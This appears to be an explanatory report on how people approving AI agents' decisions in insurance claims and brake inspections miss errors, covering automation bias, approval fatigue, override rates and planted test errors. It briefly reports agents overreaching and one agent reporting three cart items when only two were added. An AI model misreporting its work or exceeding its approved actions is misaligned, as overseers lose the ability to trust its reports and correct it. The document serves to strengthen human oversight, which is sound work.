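Claims approvers often receive a recommendation along with the evidence, and doctors have worked this way for longer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who believed an AI product was suggesting ratings for mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

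| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Other medical studies usually find smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 analysis of several studies, which found that wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

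People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgement, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy West Point and members of the public both rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

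These results can be reconciled. People who have already formed an opinion tend to keep it, whether or not the AI is right, but people who see the AI's answer first may never form an independent opinion. Most claims approvers see the AI's answer first.

In a review of 106 experiments, summarised in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of studies. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A company whose agent is more accurate than its managers therefore can't assume that their approval improves the result.

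### Do these results apply to claims and brakes?

No one in these experiments was deciding a real claim or releasing a real van. Volunteers and paid testers have less reason to be careful than a manager who is responsible for the decision. One review of research on AI explanations, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found much weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Claims managers may therefore do better than the table suggests.

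In other ways their job is harder. A programmer who doubts a piece of code can run it and see the result within seconds. A claims manager can't test whether the other driver's neck hurts, and may have to wait weeks for a medical report. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was also visible on the screen, whereas a claims file may be misleading because the agent never contacted a witness.

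Hossain and colleagues' invoice example is probably the closest to claims work, since the problem was hidden in earlier steps. A payment of $18,400 to the right person can look just as harmless if the agent took the figure from a repair estimate that the garage later withdrew. The mammogram experiment is the closest match for brake inspections, because a mechanic who first reads "no defects found" may look less carefully. But a mechanic can measure the brake pads, which gives a more definite answer than most mammograms do.

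Claims staff notice some errors. TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026) reports that 98% of the reviews on the job site Glassdoor in which claims adjusters mentioned AI were negative. One adjuster described having to correct misfiled claims and faulty summaries. However, people with complaints are more likely to write reviews, and adjusters can't report errors they missed.

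### Why do approvers miss mistakes?

One reason approvers miss mistakes is the number of requests. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Many people stop reading the requests or switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approvals may just reflect fatigue, so a company should be wary of treating them as proof that its staff want fewer checks.

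Lack of time is a separate problem from the number of claims, because an approver with only three claims a day may still have one minute for each. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference may be the time it took to fix the code. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that research on time pressure itself is mixed, but nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds.

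More time doesn't help approvers who lack the necessary facts. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55% of the bad requests when they saw a short description, and 32.5% when they could read the full log. Too much detail can also hide an error. In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent reported adding three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed the report, although the cart contained only two.

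Approvers may also feel pressure to agree. This is hard to study in a laboratory, where nobody's pay or promotion depends on the answer. That is one reason the documents on staff incentives matter in the UnitedHealth case. A company can also create such pressure by accident, for example by letting managers approve with one click but making them write three paragraphs to reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

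The last cause is a loss of skill over years. A handler who no longer investigates claims may forget what a suspicious one looks like, and a new handler may never learn. The best-known evidence comes from a study of four Polish medical centres that began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies (Budzyń et al., 2025). Doctors there found at least one such growth in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the decline. A claims department could reduce the risk by having each handler investigate some claims without the agent.

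### Which remedies work?

Fairly good evidence supports asking approvers to make their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Judging by Berger and colleagues' figures, a drawback may be that people who have already made up their minds often ignore good advice.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without being influenced by the AI. When Berger and colleagues applied this rule to their existing data, it was on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the subject.

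However, the design did about 12 points worse in cases where the AI was wrong. The gain came from the AI being right 77% of the time, and from second reviewers who often agreed with it. The design may suit claims, where the aim is to decide as many correctly as possible. It would be dangerous for brake checks, because the agent and a second mechanic could outvote the mechanic who found the defect. For safety decisions, a company should let any one objection keep the van in the yard.

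Reducing the number of approval requests isn't enough to help people catch an agent's mistakes. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for when the agent could act alone, had to ask, or must never act. They received 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for people who were asked to approve every action, yet they blocked fewer overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people without such rules. Yan added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, so part of the gap may reflect who was in it.

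What people are asked to approve may matter more than how often they are asked. Anthropic's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Some of those plan rejections are probably matters of taste, but a plan is also easier to judge against what the person wanted than a single technical command is. A claims manager would likewise do better with one request to settle the whole $18,400 claim than with nine requests about its invoices.

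Presenting the evidence better probably helps too. With Hossain and colleagues' rearranged display, people made fewer bad approvals than with the log (24.2% against 32.5%) and decided about five seconds faster. Each group had only 20 people, so the difference in approvals could be due to chance. Giving people the facts at all led to a much larger improvement than rearranging them.

None of these experiments tested a workload limit, but attention fell during Anthropic's sessions, which suggests that shorter ones would help. Even at the start of a session, the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands. Limits would therefore work best along with other changes, such as having software block the clearest errors so that people can spend longer on the rest.

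Planted test cases may improve approvers' attention as well as measure it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first round, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the increase. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These small numbers suggest that the effect of a single reminder fades quickly and that a company should plant errors regularly.

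### What does a low override rate mean?

Many companies track how often approvers reject or change the agent's proposals. This override rate is easy to collect and easy to misread. Suppose two claims departments each review 1,000 proposals:

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals the approvers reject | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
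| Mistakes that get through | 0 | 90 |

A department with a good agent and attentive approvers can have the same override rate as one with a poor agent and approvers who hardly look, so a manager who compared only override rates would see no difference.

Planted errors separate the two. If each department secretly adds 50 wrong proposals, A's approvers should catch nearly all of them and B's only about 5. The share they catch is *d* in the earlier formula for payment thresholds. If every real override was justified, the override rate *r* equals the agent's error rate *p* multiplied by *d*, so

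*p* = *r* / *d*.

For Department B, this gives an agent error rate of 1% / 0.1 = 10%, which the company has learned without rechecking all 1,000 claims.

The threshold formula alone would not have revealed the problem, because it depends on *p* × *d*, which is 1% in both departments. With a $40 review, the threshold is $4,000 for both. Review is equally worthwhile in each, but Department B still sends out 90 wrong payments or refusals.

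A test with 50 planted errors gives only a rough estimate. If the approvers catch 40, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. An extra zero on a payment tests only basic attention. To test whether approvers investigate, the company can give them a file that omits the one witness who contradicts the agent. Testing a mechanic requires a van with a known defect, because a false maintenance record can't show whether the mechanic takes off the wheel.

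Airports test their screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI companies, which would count the planted flaws that get past both the monitoring software and the people behind it. A claims department that plants flawed requests should tell staff that tests take place, use invented claimants so that real claims aren't delayed, and make sure the approval gate never carries out a planted request. It should also avoid punishing people for individual misses. If the whole team catches only 10% of the flaws, the fault is probably in the workload or the evidence files, and blaming an approver would hold that person responsible for a failure they had little control over.

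A higher override rate should never be a target, because approvers could meet it by rejecting good proposals. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores and reports that only some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could change the outcome.

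A company can plant only the errors it has thought of, so it also needs to have someone recheck a random sample of approved claims each month from the original evidence, and to compare the results across months. The drug company whose AI tool underrated incidents at one site found the mistake through such a comparison.
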